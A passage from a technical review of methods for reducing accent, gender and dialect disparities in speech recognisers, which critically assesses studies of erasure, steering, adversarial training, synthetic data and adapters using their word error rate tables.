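TIMIT is a collection of sentences read by speakers of several American dialects. Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect on recognition as minimal. That description is fair for wav2vec 2.0 but understates the effect on HuBERT, which made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech.

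The paper does not report WER separately for men and women, so the experiment doesn't show whether erasure made either model fairer. In a test set with equal amounts of speech from men and women, overall WER can stay at 2.8% whether the gap between their error rates closes, doubles or stays the same.

There is also reason to doubt that gender information causes the gap. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify gender from Whisper's encoder in 19 languages and compared their success with the relative difference between women's and men's error rates. The correlation was −0.65, meaning that women tended to do better relative to men in languages where gender was easier to identify, and in some they had the lower error rate. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that making gender harder to identify could reduce disparities. But where women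 have the higher error rate, the correlation suggests the opposite, because women tended to do relatively worse in languages where gender was harder to identify. The study covered only 19 languages and tested no intervention, so it doesn't show that erasing gender would hurt women. It does show that a model can represent gender clearly without recognising women's speech less accurately than men's.

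### Halving the accent component

For accent, the most direct test is *ACES*, in which Swapnil Parekh edited a recogniser's representations and measured WER for each accent. The recogniser was the 12-layer base version of wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. The test recordings came from Common Voice, with 100 utterances from each of seven accent groups. Parekh tried several layers and numbers of directions and chose eight directions at the third layer, from which a probe identified the accent 96.3% of the time. Projection with α = 0.5 then halved the accent component. The WERs, in per cent, were:

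| Accent | Original | Accent component halved | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 19.4 | 19.3 | −0.1 |
| African | 27.1 | 27.5 | +0.4 |
| Bermudian | 30.9 | 30.8 | −0.1 |
| Singaporean | 31.9 | 32.2 | +0.3 |
| Welsh | 39.4 | 40.1 | +0.7 |
| Malaysian | 39.8 | 40.4 | +0.6 |
| Indian | 40.7 | 41.0 | +0.3 |
| Mean | 32.7 | 33.0 | +0.3 |
| Best-to-worst gap (points) | 21.3 | 21.7 | +0.4 |

Parekh concludes that the features that identify accent are "deeply entangled" with those needed for recognition, and that erasing them does the most harm to accents the model already handles badly. The samples are too small to establish either claim. If the sentences averaged ten words, each accent's sample had about 1,000 words, and the wider gap comes from about three extra errors on Indian speech and one fewer on US speech. WER rose for five of the seven accents, but at least five would rise 23%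 of the time if a rise and a fall were equally likely for each accent. The increases also don't consistently follow the initial error rates, since WER rose less for Indian speakers, who had the highest initial rate, than for African speakers, who had the second lowest.

*ACES* compares the same utterances before and after the edit, which removes one source of noise, but it gives no confidence intervals. It also does not report the effect of halving eight random directions, so any disturbance of that size might have caused part of the damage. When Parekh refitted the accent directions on random halves of the data, the two results were about 50 degrees apart, where 0 would mean identical and 90 unrelated. Some of what the edit removed was therefore probably specific to the sample. The edit may also have removed differences in microphones or rooms, since recording conditions can vary with accent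 in Common Voice.

Halving a component doesn't erase it either. A later layer could restore the original by doubling what is left, much as the early layers in Krishnan's experiment restored gender. *ACES* therefore provides little evidence about the effect of complete erasure. It is better evidence against a large and easy gain, because halving these eight directions should have noticeably narrowed the 21-point gap if they had caused much of it and done little else.

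In a stress test, Parekh also made inaudible changes to the audio. Changes aimed along the accent directions widened the gap to 31.8 points, and changes aimed along random directions widened it to 30.9 points.

Editing a single layer may be too narrow. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, trained a minimal recogniser on each layer of seven self-supervised models and of Whisper's encoder. Children and non-native speakers already had higher error rates at the first layer, and the gaps were close to their widest at the layers where overall WER was lowest. The gaps probably widen partly because they are measured in percentage points, and a layer that yields useless transcripts for everyone leaves little room for a gap. But because the disparity is present from the first layer, there is no single later point where it enters the model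 and an engineer could intercept it.

### Steering towards the standard accent

An engineer can shift a speaker's representations to fit the recogniser's existing boundary instead of deleting the accent component. In the vowel example, suppose the recogniser has learned the best boundary for group A and applies it to everyone. Group B's average "say", at (4, −1), lies on that boundary, so the recogniser gets half of group B's recordings of the word wrong. Subtracting 4 from the first number in each of group B's representations moves the group's average onto group A's. Group B's error rate is then 3.7% on both words, and the two vowels stay the same distance apart.

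Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, tried this on Qwen2-Audio-7B, an Alibaba model that accepts both speech and text. For each of eight accents, they collected pairs of recordings in which an accented speaker and a standard speaker read the same sentence. They averaged each side's representations at one encoder layer, subtracted the accented average from the standard one, and scaled the result to length one. The outcome is a steering vector v. During transcription, they added it at every moment of the recording:

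h′ = h + αv

Steering worked best at layers 15 to 19 of the 32, while steering at the last layer caused severe errors. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned a small number of parameters for each accent. The test speakers and sentences were new to both methods. The WERs, in per cent, were:

| Accent | Training pairs for fine-tuning | Original | Steered | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
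| Scottish | 197 | 26.7 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| South African | 44 | 29.9 | 4.4 | 27.1 |
| Canadian | 51 | 37.3 | 3.5 | 32.6 |
| Northern Irish | 49 | 36.3 | 6.6 | 31.6 |
| Irish | 87 | 31.9 | 6.4 | 30.3 |
| Arabic | 802 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| Hindi | 790 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Spanish | 796 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The test set exaggerates these very large reductions, because Sun and colleagues chose half of its utterances from those that the original model had transcribed with errors. Almost any small change to the model would probably remove some of those errors. The selection is presumably also why Canadians appear to have a higher WER than any of the second-language speakers. The researchers also tried every layer at four strengths on the same utterances they used for the final comparison, which favours steering. They did not report WERs for standard speakers or any change in the gap between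 groups.

Steering compensates for an accent without removing anything the model has learned. Adding the same vector to all of a speaker's representations leaves the differences between them intact, and the training data's influence on the model is unchanged. The original errors return when the vector is removed. Choosing the right vector also requires knowing the speaker's accent, whereas erasure is meant to make accent irrelevant. Steering also depends on the dominant accent, because it moves other speakers' representations towards the sounds that the model learned from that accent. Making the model worse at the dominant accent first would therefore give steering a poorer target.

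The later study *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (Herron, Colagrande and colleagues, 2026) found that the method of computing the vector matters a great deal. The researchers first repeated the subtraction without requiring speakers to read the same sentences, since few collections contain matched recordings. This subtraction barely lowered error rates, even when they picked the best layer and strength in hindsight. They then kept the recogniser's parameters fixed and trained the vectors on transcribed speech, so that adding them reduced recognition errors.

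The trained vectors worked much better. On voice commands from 1,038 speakers, one vector per layer, shared by all speakers, lowered Whisper-small's character error rate from 3.87% to 2.89%. Separate vectors for 100 clusters of similar-sounding speakers lowered it to 2.65%. The shared vectors therefore achieved about four-fifths of the improvement, probably by adapting the model to short commands or to the style of the transcripts.

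Error rates fell most for the speakers who originally had the highest. The spread in error rates between groups also narrowed for every attribute and model except age in Whisper. However, Herron and colleagues measured spread by the standard deviation, which shrinks when every group's error rate falls by the same proportion. Even so, recognition improved for the worst-served speakers without getting worse for those already served well, which erasing gender or accent has not achieved.

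### Does entanglement put a floor under disparity?

If the directions for accent and words overlap, some disparity may be unavoidable until they are separated. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) turn this idea into a mathematical bound in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*. To measure the overlap, they used a Google speech generator to produce 28,800 clips, with 120 sentences in each of 24 voices and ten speaking styles. The voices combined two genders, three age bands and four accents. Every voice reads every sentence in every style, so differences between the voices can't come from what they say.

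For each encoder, they find the m = 8 directions that best distinguish the sentences and the eight that best distinguish the voices. The angles θ₁ to θ₈ between these two sets give the leakage:

Λ = (1/m) Σ cos²θᵢ

Leakage is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. Now suppose a later part of the system reads the representation z through a weighted sum w·z. The disparity D is the difference between two groups' average values of that sum. If δ is the distance between the groups' average representations, and ρ² is the share of w that lies along the sentence directions, then

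average of D² ≥ ρ²δ²Λ/m

If the difference between the groups points in a random direction among the voice directions, a fraction Λ of its squared length lies, on average, along the sentence directions. A weighted sum that points in a random sentence direction then picks up 1/m of that. With ρ = δ = 1, a leakage of 0.29 gives a typical disparity of at least 0.19, and cutting leakage to 0.08 reduces this lower bound to 0.10.

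The bound is correct under its assumptions, but these fit accent poorly. It assumes that a representation is the sum of separate contributions from sentence, voice and style, plus noise, so an accent would shift every sentence's representation by the same amount. Real accents change some sounds and leave others alone, as in the vowel example. The bound also applies to weighted sums, whereas a recogniser is non-linear. Finally, the bound is an average over random directions, which a trained recogniser may not use.

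Most importantly, D measures the difference between two groups' average outputs, not an error rate. A recogniser can transcribe both groups perfectly and still produce different average outputs for them. The bound therefore sets a minimum for the difference in outputs, but does not prove that any gap in WER is unavoidable.

Across ten encoders, leakage ranged from 0.29 for Microsoft's WavLM to 0.56 for NVIDIA's Parakeet, and its correlation with measured disparity was 0.93. Some correlation is expected, because the formula makes average disparity depend directly on leakage whenever w lies along the sentence directions. Shamsaie and Modarressi reply that they measured disparity separately, using 4,000 directions and group differences. The correlation therefore tests how well the formula describes real representations, but it is not evidence about transcription.

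Their repair method, ORCA, is more relevant to recognition. It adds a small adapter network to a frozen encoder, with three outputs that learn to distinguish sentences, voices and styles. A penalty pushes the three sets of directions towards being perpendicular, and every training batch contains equal numbers of clips from each voice. ORCA therefore keeps accent information but tries to separate it from information about words.

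ORCA cut leakage from 0.29 to 0.08 with WavLM. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained a simple recogniser on LibriSpeech using the adapted representations, and tested it on real conversations from the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus. WER fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served accent group and from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served. The gap narrowed from 12.6 points to 8.6, and every accent group improved.

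Separation accounts for only part of that gain. Without the penalty for overlapping directions, the adapter still narrowed the gap to 10.4 points, so the penalty contributed 1.8 of the 4 points. The adapter's training data also included real recordings balanced across groups, and this more varied speech may explain some of the rest. When the researchers added ORCA to Whisper-large-v3, leakage fell from 0.51 to 0.11, but they left Whisper's own transcription system unchanged and its WER stayed the same. They have not yet shown that separating accent from words improves the transcripts of a finished recogniser.

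For closed models, whose representations outsiders can't inspect, Shamsaie and Modarressi compared answers instead. They played the synthetic voices to OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, which hold spoken conversations, and asked a comprehension question about each sentence. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
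| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| Best-to-worst gap (points) | 5.7 | 4.8 |

The gaps between age bands were 3.2 and 2.5 points. Changing only the voice also altered the models' responses, about a fifth as much as changing the sentence did. Shamsaie and Modarressi call this a sign of entanglement, but we can't tell from the responses alone how a model represents information internally. A model could represent accent and words separately and still misrecognise unfamiliar vowels.

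These gaps conflict less than they seem to with the multiple-choice test by Wei and colleagues, in which accent hardly mattered. Scores for the Indian voices here were only two to three points below those for the American ones, and the largest gaps involved accents that Wei's English test left out. OpenAI's model also shows a gap, so the effect isn't limited to Google's model processing Google's voices. But Google's speech generator may still produce Mandarin-accented English that is less clear than the English of real Mandarin speakers.

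## Can a recogniser be trained to ignore accent?

Projection deletes part of a representation after the recogniser has learned to rely on it. Adversarial training instead discourages the encoder from representing accent while the model is still learning, so the rest of the network can adjust. Engineers can use it from the start or to fine-tune an existing recogniser, and the second use makes it a candidate for feature-level unlearning. Most of its published benefits are small, and the largest may have another cause.

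### Reversing the gradient

The method connects two networks to one encoder. A transcription network predicts the words from the encoder's representations, and an accent classifier predicts the speaker's accent from the same representations. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the classifier. It passes representations forward unchanged, but when training sends the classifier's gradient back to the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −λ. In a study at Amazon, Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *reDAT*, write each training step as

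θ_E ← θ_E − α(∇L_R − λ∇L_C)

θ_C ← θ_C − α∇L_C

θ_R ← θ_R − α∇L_R

where θ_E, θ_C and θ_R are the parameters of the encoder, classifier and transcription network, L_R is the recognition loss, L_C is the classifier's loss and α is the step size. The classifier learns to detect accent, while the encoder learns to make accent harder to detect without losing the words.

The weight λ sets the balance between those two aims. Suppose increasing one encoder parameter by a unit lowers the recognition loss by 0.5 and the classifier's loss by 2. With λ = 0.1, the encoder's objective falls by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so training increases the parameter. With λ = 1, the same increase would raise the objective by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so training decreases the parameter and recognition gets worse.

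Hu and colleagues prove that, against the best possible classifier, gradient reversal minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between accents, which is zero only if every accent produces the same distribution of representations. Reaching zero would prevent even non-linear classifiers from detecting accent. LEACE doesn't prevent this because it only requires the accents to have equal average representations. But the proof considers only the classifier's loss, and in practice the recognition loss may push the encoder to preserve differences between accents. Real classifiers are also rarely the best possible.

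### Using accent before discarding it

The vowel example from the discussion of projection shows why removing accent information during training might work better. Group A's recordings averaged (3, 2) for "see" and (1, −2) for "say", and group B's averaged (8, 1) and (4, −1). Projection raised group B's lowest possible error rate from 1.3% to 15.9%.

An encoder that is still learning can do better if it can identify the accent from the rest of the recording. It can subtract 4 from group B's first number, add the two numbers together and pass on only the sum. The sum then averages 5 for "see" and −1 for "say" in both groups. Once the word is known, the sum gives no further information about accent, and the error rate is 1.7% for both groups.

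To ignore accent, a recogniser's early layers have to detect it before the later ones discard it. The classifier's position therefore matters, because attaching it too early may make the encoder lose the accent before using it to interpret ambiguous vowels. Hu and colleagues attached theirs after the second of five encoder layers. Some other versions first train the middle layers to represent the speaker more clearly, then use gradient reversal near the end.

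Training may not find such a solution. No study appears to have compared removal during training with removal afterwards on the same recogniser and speakers. Separate studies can't be used to determine which works better, because their models, accents and amounts of training data differ.

### Early results

Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018), in *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, compared gradient reversal with its opposite, in which the encoder learns to identify the speaker as well as the words. Their classifier identified individual speakers rather than accents. They concluded that the impact of either method on the acoustic model "seems minor".

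*AIPNet* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses a more elaborate method for accents. It trains two encoders before the system learns to transcribe. The first is trained to produce output from which a classifier cannot identify the accent, and the second to produce output from which it can. A decoder has to reconstruct the original sound from both outputs, which discourages the first encoder from discarding speech information. A penalty keeps the second encoder's output steady over time, since an accent usually lasts for a whole recording while the words change. The recogniser is then trained on the first encoder's output.

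The researchers used 3,800 hours of transcribed English in nine accents. These are the WERs, in per cent:

| Speakers' accent | All accents pooled | Recogniser told the accent | Gradient reversal | AIPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Canadian | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Filipino | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Latin American | 7.8 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| British | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
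| French | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Korean | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Indian | 11.2 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| Vietnamese | 13.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Average | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Plain gradient reversal did no better on average than pooling the data, though it lowered WER for the worst-served group by a point. AIPNet's average WER was 0.3 points lower than pooling's, and Indian speakers saw the largest drop, at 1.3 points. When Chen and colleagues kept the adversarial loss while training the recogniser, WER rose for every accent and the average reached 10.1%.

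AIPNet helped more when only the US recordings had transcripts, lowering the average WER from 29.9% to 27.9%. US speakers benefited too. Adding machine-made transcripts for the other accents and keeping the adversarial loss brought the average down to 24.6%, compared with 25.0% for plain gradient reversal. But WER for US speakers was then 11.8%, while most of the comparison systems stayed below 10%. *Best of Both Worlds* (2021) also addressed this shortage of transcripts by applying adversarial training to an already trained recogniser.

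### Amazon's 13%

Hu and colleagues trained on 23,000 hours of voice commands: 13,000 from the United States, 6,000 from Britain and 4,000 from India. They tested on Australian speech as an unseen accent. They published only relative WERs, in which 1 is the pooled system's WER for native US speakers, a figure below 10%:

| | US, native | US, non-native | British, native | British, non-native | Australian |
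|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accents pooled | 1.000 | 1.472 | 1.315 | 1.574 | 1.393 |
| Recogniser told the accent | 0.981 | 1.528 | 1.284 | 1.540 | 1.574 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.985 | 1.448 | 1.293 | 1.567 | 1.373 |
| Relabelled, eight clusters | 0.969 | 1.472 | 1.270 | 1.465 | 1.359 |
| Relabelled, soft labels | 0.973 | 1.409 | 1.309 | 1.440 | 1.388 |

The paper's headline result is a WER up to 13% lower on unseen accents. That figure compares 1.373 with 1.574, the result for a recogniser that needs an accent label and had none for Australian. Compared with pooling, gradient reversal lowered Australian WER by only 1.4%.

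A country label such as "British" covers both native and non-native speakers, so training a recogniser to hide it need not make the two groups' representations more alike. Hu and colleagues therefore relabelled the recordings, either grouping them into eight clusters by sound or giving each a soft label, such as 70% British and 30% Indian. With soft labels, relative WER for non-native speakers in Britain fell from 1.574 under pooling to 1.440, while native speakers' hardly changed, so the gap between them halved. In the US the gap narrowed by less than a tenth, and the paper gives no margins of error.

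### French and German accents at Delft

Much larger gains appear in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Li (2023), in *Mitigating Regional Accent Bias in ASR Systems*, trained recognisers on more than 430 hours of transcribed standard French or German from Common Voice. The adversarial versions also received untranscribed accented speech, 25 hours in French and 97 in German. The WERs, in per cent, were:

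| French | Standard training | Adversarial | German | Standard training | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 9.6 | Standard | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Belgium | 23.2 | 9.8 | North Rhine-Westphalia | 18.3 | 10.0 |
| Canada | 29.9 | 17.4 | Austria | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Switzerland | 24.4 | 9.3 | Alemannic* | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| Benin* | 34.3 | 20.8 | Lower Rhine* | 18.0 | 9.4 |
| Réunion* | 24.4 | 9.1 | Ruhr* | 14.5 | 6.9 |
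| South-west France* | 24.1 | 10.0 | Saarland* | 18.4 | 10.5 |

An asterisk marks an accent that was absent from training. If accent removal produced these gains, they would be by far the best evidence for it, since standard speakers lost only 0.2 points.

Several of Li's results suggest another cause. Using half an hour of speech per accent worked about as well as using all of it. The best German model's representations still visibly clustered by accent, and a version that mixed the accents together did slightly worse. In another variant, Li removed the reversal layer and trained the classifier to give every accent equal probability. A classifier can do that by ignoring its input, so this training puts little pressure on the encoder to remove accent information. Yet the average WER was almost the same as with gradient reversal. In French it was 12.5%, compared with 12.3% for gradient reversal,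 and in German it was 8.7% for both.

One possible explanation is batch normalisation, which the encoder uses to rescale its internal values using averages over the recordings it processes. Accented recordings would change those averages even if the classifier had no effect. Li could have tested this by passing the same recordings through the encoder with λ set to zero. The thesis also covers only read speech. In an earlier Delft study of non-native Dutch, adversarial training improved recognition of read speech but worsened recognition of conversational speech.

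### FairASR and spectrogram masking

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FairASR*, combined gradient reversal with contrastive learning, which trains a model to place some pairs of recordings close together and others far apart. One loss pulls each recording towards an altered copy of itself. A second would normally pull together recordings from the same demographic group, but the researchers reversed its gradient so that the groups mix. They trained and tested on Fair-Speech, with these WERs by ethnic group, in per cent:

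| | First loss only | FairASR |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 4.14 | 4.86 |
| White | 5.07 | 5.44 |
| Asian | 5.41 | 5.56 |
| Native American | 6.66 | 6.74 |
| Middle Eastern | 6.84 | 6.47 |
| Pacific Islander | 7.13 | 7.33 |
| Black | 8.87 | 9.52 |
| Best-to-worst gap (points) | 4.73 | 4.66 |

Kim and colleagues report that the ethnic gap fell from 53.3% to 48.9%, but they divide the gap by the worst group's WER, so the figure can fall when that group does worse. In percentage points, the gap barely moved. Women's WER rose from 5.31% to 5.68% and men's from 8.00% to 8.47%, which widened the gender gap by 0.1 points but lowered the reported figure. The age gap also widened by 0.1 points. The gaps by income and first language narrowed, but only because the better-served groups lost more accuracy.

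Raising the adversarial weight λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the WER for Black speakers to 9.22%, which was still higher than without the adversarial loss. Fair-Speech does not identify its speakers, so the same people probably appear in both the training and test sets.

Sameti, Harfi Moridani and colleagues (2025), in *Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking*, mask accent cues in some of the training audio. They train a classifier to identify accents from spectrograms, then use a technique called Grad-CAM to score how much each region of a spectrogram contributed to the classifier's decision. They blank out the highest-scoring regions and fine-tune Whisper on both masked and unmasked recordings.

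With Whisper-tiny, masking gave a WER of 23.4% on accented English and 26.7% on unseen accents, compared with 26.1% and 29.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on LibriSpeech. Random masking did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On LibriSpeech, WER was 6.8% with masking and 7.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. In Persian, masking lowered Whisper-medium's WER on regional accents from 70.4% to 67.5% and raised it on standard speech from 30.7% to 31.1%. Sameti and colleagues report no WER for individual accents, and it is unclear whether the comparison models received the same accented recordings. The English classifier learned "standard" speech from LibriSpeech audiobooks and every other accent from the Edinburgh corpus of conversations, so some of the regions it flagged may have marked the type of recording instead of the accent.

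### Should a recogniser ignore accent?

Lin and colleagues, citing a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg, warn that even when training appears to remove an attribute, a new classifier can often recover it from the finished representations. This is because the encoder was trained against one particular classifier, and another may use different clues. Training can also be unstable and sensitive to the classifier's size. Li describes one failure in which the classifier stops learning before the encoder does, which leaves the encoder without a useful gradient.

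Most versions also need a group label for each training speaker, which recordings often lack. Using speaker identity as the target avoids this problem, but Herron and colleagues found that this form of adversarial fine-tuning had a negligible effect on group gaps in self-supervised models. *De-Speakerizing Accented ASR* (Sun, 2026) proposes removing speaker identity from a frozen Whisper model's accent features, but does not yet report results.

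A follow-up study by Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, suggests why hiding the speaker did so little. It distinguishes two problems. A group's speech sounds may be shifted in the representations, or they may be centred in the right place but more scattered. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify speech sounds, using either one group's voices or a balanced mix. If shifts were the main problem, training on a group's own voices should have helped that group considerably. It helped some groups slightly, but classifiers trained only on children did no better on children. In the later layers, the same groups did worst regardless of the training data, and their sounds were more scattered. Adversarial training changed neither pattern.

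Scatter is a much harder problem for this method than a shift. Suppose "see" and "say" are 4 units apart for both groups, but recordings vary with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The error rates would be 2.3% for group A and 15.9% for group B. A classifier could often tell the groups apart by this difference in scatter, which the encoder can remove either by making group B's representations more precise or by making group A's noisier. The adversarial loss rewards both equally, although the second makes recognition worse for group A without improving it for group B. Herron and colleagues studied only short, clean voice commands and models of at most about 300 million parameters, and errors in locating the sounds automatically may have added to the scatter for some groups.

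The opposite approach is to give the recogniser the accent as an input, or to train it to identify accent as a second task. In the AIPNet and Amazon comparisons, supplying the accent worked about as well as gradient reversal for accents in the training data, but failed on Australian speech. Lin and colleagues collect mixed evidence on the second task. Adding an accent classifier to a Spanish recogniser helped the worst-recognised accent most in one design, but raised WER for every accent in another. In English, it improved recognition of all accents but did not consistently narrow the gaps between them.

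Changing the training data may be more dependable than training for invariance. Elghazaly (2025), in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, compared training for gender invariance with balancing the speakers in the training data. Balancing carried over more consistently to new collections of speech, although the invariance method also improved fairness there with little loss of accuracy.

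Training a recogniser to ignore dialect completely is the wrong aim. Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that recognisers should treat different varieties of speech as legitimate instead of enforcing a standard. Ignoring dialect could also cause transcription errors. Habitual "be" in "she be working" is evidence that the speaker uses African American English, so representations that revealed nothing about dialect could not reliably preserve the "be". An encoder can safely discard differences in pronunciation once it has identified the word, but it needs to keep differences in grammar because they belong in the transcript.

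## Do added data, reweighting and adaptation work better?

Unlearning, erasure and adversarial training all remove information from a recogniser. Most other remedies add training speech from the group it recognises poorly, add a few parameters for that group's accent, or give that group's errors more weight in the training loss. These remedies usually lower the group's word error rate (WER), often with little loss of accuracy for other speakers, but they narrow the gap between groups less reliably.

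### Finding speech the company already has

A company may already hold the speech it needs among its users' untranscribed recordings. Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) searched Google's recordings for such speech in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*. Only 5% of the transcribed voice queries used to train their recogniser came from southern states, and a dialect classifier labelled 2% of those as African American English (AAE).

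They had trained that classifier on about 43 hours of AAE from interviews and YouTube, plus recordings of other varieties. They ran it over untranscribed queries from southern regions and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas, and kept about 8.4 million that it scored as AAE. A larger recogniser transcribed these, and the researchers fine-tuned the smaller one on the result. The WERs on southern AAE and on mainstream speech, in per cent, were:

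| Fine-tuning speech | Mainstream | AAE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| All AAE queries found | 5.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| AAE queries from large cities only | 5.4 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| AAE queries from the South only | 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Using all the queries Garg and colleagues found improved AAE recognition without making it worse for mainstream speakers. They stress that southern queries alone gave the smallest disparity, but both groups then had higher WERs than with the full set, so part of the narrowing came from worse recognition of mainstream speakers. On short phrases that occurred in both varieties, fine-tuning lowered AAE WER from 2.1% to 1.8%, which suggests that the recogniser got better at AAE pronunciation and not just at predicting words.

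The same classifier also chose the test recordings, so the benefit to AAE speakers it misses is unknown. It found 94.7% of the AAE in 100 hand-checked queries but only 30.6% in a larger set. The gain was smaller on a second test set, from large cities, where AAE WER fell from 6.6% to 6.4% and mainstream WER rose from 4.3% to 4.4%. The smaller recogniser would also have been trained on any errors the larger one made in transcribing AAE.

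Recordings from existing products also contain little natural AAE, because Black users have learned to change how they talk to these systems, according to Howard University, which collected AAE speech with Google. The partners instead recruited volunteers at community events and gathered 600 hours of speech covering 32 states. Howard owns the collection and at first opened it only to historically Black colleges and universities, though Google may use it to improve its products.

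### Synthetic accents

A speech generator can produce accented speech where real recordings are scarce. Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, converted American audiobook recordings into seven other accents and mixed them with real LibriSpeech recordings in a ratio of one to four. A recogniser trained from scratch on the mixture improved slightly on real speakers. WER fell from 33.9% to 32.2% for Mandarin speakers of English, from 24.7% to 23.4% for Arabic speakers, and from 4.1% to 3.8% on LibriSpeech. It hardly changed for European accents, most of which were missing from the synthetic set.

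A second recogniser, pretrained only on native speech, got worse. Its WER for Mandarin speakers rose from 34.2% to 37.3%. Klumpp and colleagues suggest that such a model may need accented speech in its pretraining data.

Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, investigated why synthetic accents help at all. They tuned a speech generator to one speaker's voice with ten recordings, about 36 seconds in total. A language model then rewrote the sounds of each sentence, for example starting "will" with a "v" for Indian English. After fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0, they tested it on three real speakers of each accent, whose average WERs, in per cent, were:

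| Fine-tuning speech | Indian English | Korean English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| Synthetic, in the speaker's voice | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| Synthetic, with accent edits as well | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| Real accented recordings | 11.4 | 12.7 |

Matching the edits to the accent added little. Replacing the same proportion of sounds at random worked almost as well for Indian English and only modestly less well for Korean English, even though it garbled the speech so badly that Whisper-small had a WER of 47% on the "Indian" version and 93% on the "Korean" one. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from greater tolerance of varied pronunciation, not from learning the particular accent.

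Synthetic recordings helped only when there were few real ones. With three real Indian English recordings, adding 500 synthetic ones lowered WER from 19.5% to 16.8%. Adding them made results worse once there were about eight real recordings for Indian English, or about 25 for Korean English. The researchers did not test mainstream speakers, so the effect on the gap between them and these speakers is unknown.

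### Small adapters for each accent

Fine-tuning every parameter on accented speech can damage recognition of other speech. An adapter avoids this by leaving the original parameters frozen and training a small added network. In 2023, Bhatia, Sinha and colleagues, in *Don’t Stop Self-Supervision*, placed one after each of HuBERT's 24 main layers. If h is a layer's output, the next layer receives

h′ = h + U·ReLU(D·norm(h))

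where norm rescales the numbers, D and U are matrices learned for one accent, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The adapters learned by self-supervision, predicting hidden stretches of audio, so they needed no accented transcripts. Thirty hours of recordings per accent were enough, or 6.6 hours for Scottish. WER fell by 24% for Indian speakers (from 24.8% to about 18.9%) and by 28.5% for Scottish speakers (from 52.0% to about 37.2%). German and Chinese speakers of English gained 18% and 21%.

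Part of the gain on Indian English was probably specific to Common Voice, the source of the adapter's training audio. The same adapter reduced WER by only 12.6% and 6.7% on two other collections of Indian English.

Mainstream speakers need lose nothing, because the system can switch the adapter off. But it has to know when to do so. Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, found a way round this for Whisper-small. They trained a separate LoRA, or pair of small matrices A and B, for each of six non-native accents, using under three hours of transcribed speech per accent. When the speaker's accent is unknown, the system averages all n of them:

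W = W₀ + (1/n) Σ αBᵢAᵢ

W₀ is the original weight matrix and α a fixed scale. The sum is just another matrix of the same size, so the adapted model costs no more to run. The WERs, in per cent, were:

| | Non-native speakers | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| Every parameter fine-tuned | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| One LoRA for all accents | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| One encoder LoRA per accent, averaged | 11.8 | 5.8 |

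The averaged version was the most accurate for non-native speakers and barely changed accuracy on native speech. When the speaker's accent was known, giving its LoRA half the weight and splitting the rest among the other accents' LoRAs improved accuracy further and gave the best result. Using only the matching LoRA was worse than a plain average, so the accents evidently share useful information, as the Irish dialects did. Bagat and colleagues compare methods by average WER over the six accents, which doesn't show how much the worst-recognized accent improved.

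### Protecting the parameters that matter to others

Elastic weight consolidation allows every parameter to change but makes some changes expensive. In 2022, Trinh, Ghahremani and colleagues, in *Reducing Geographic Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition via Elastic Weight Consolidation*, used it to improve an Amazon recogniser for the American regions it served worst. They fine-tuned on speech from those regions with the loss

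L(θ) = L_ASR(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

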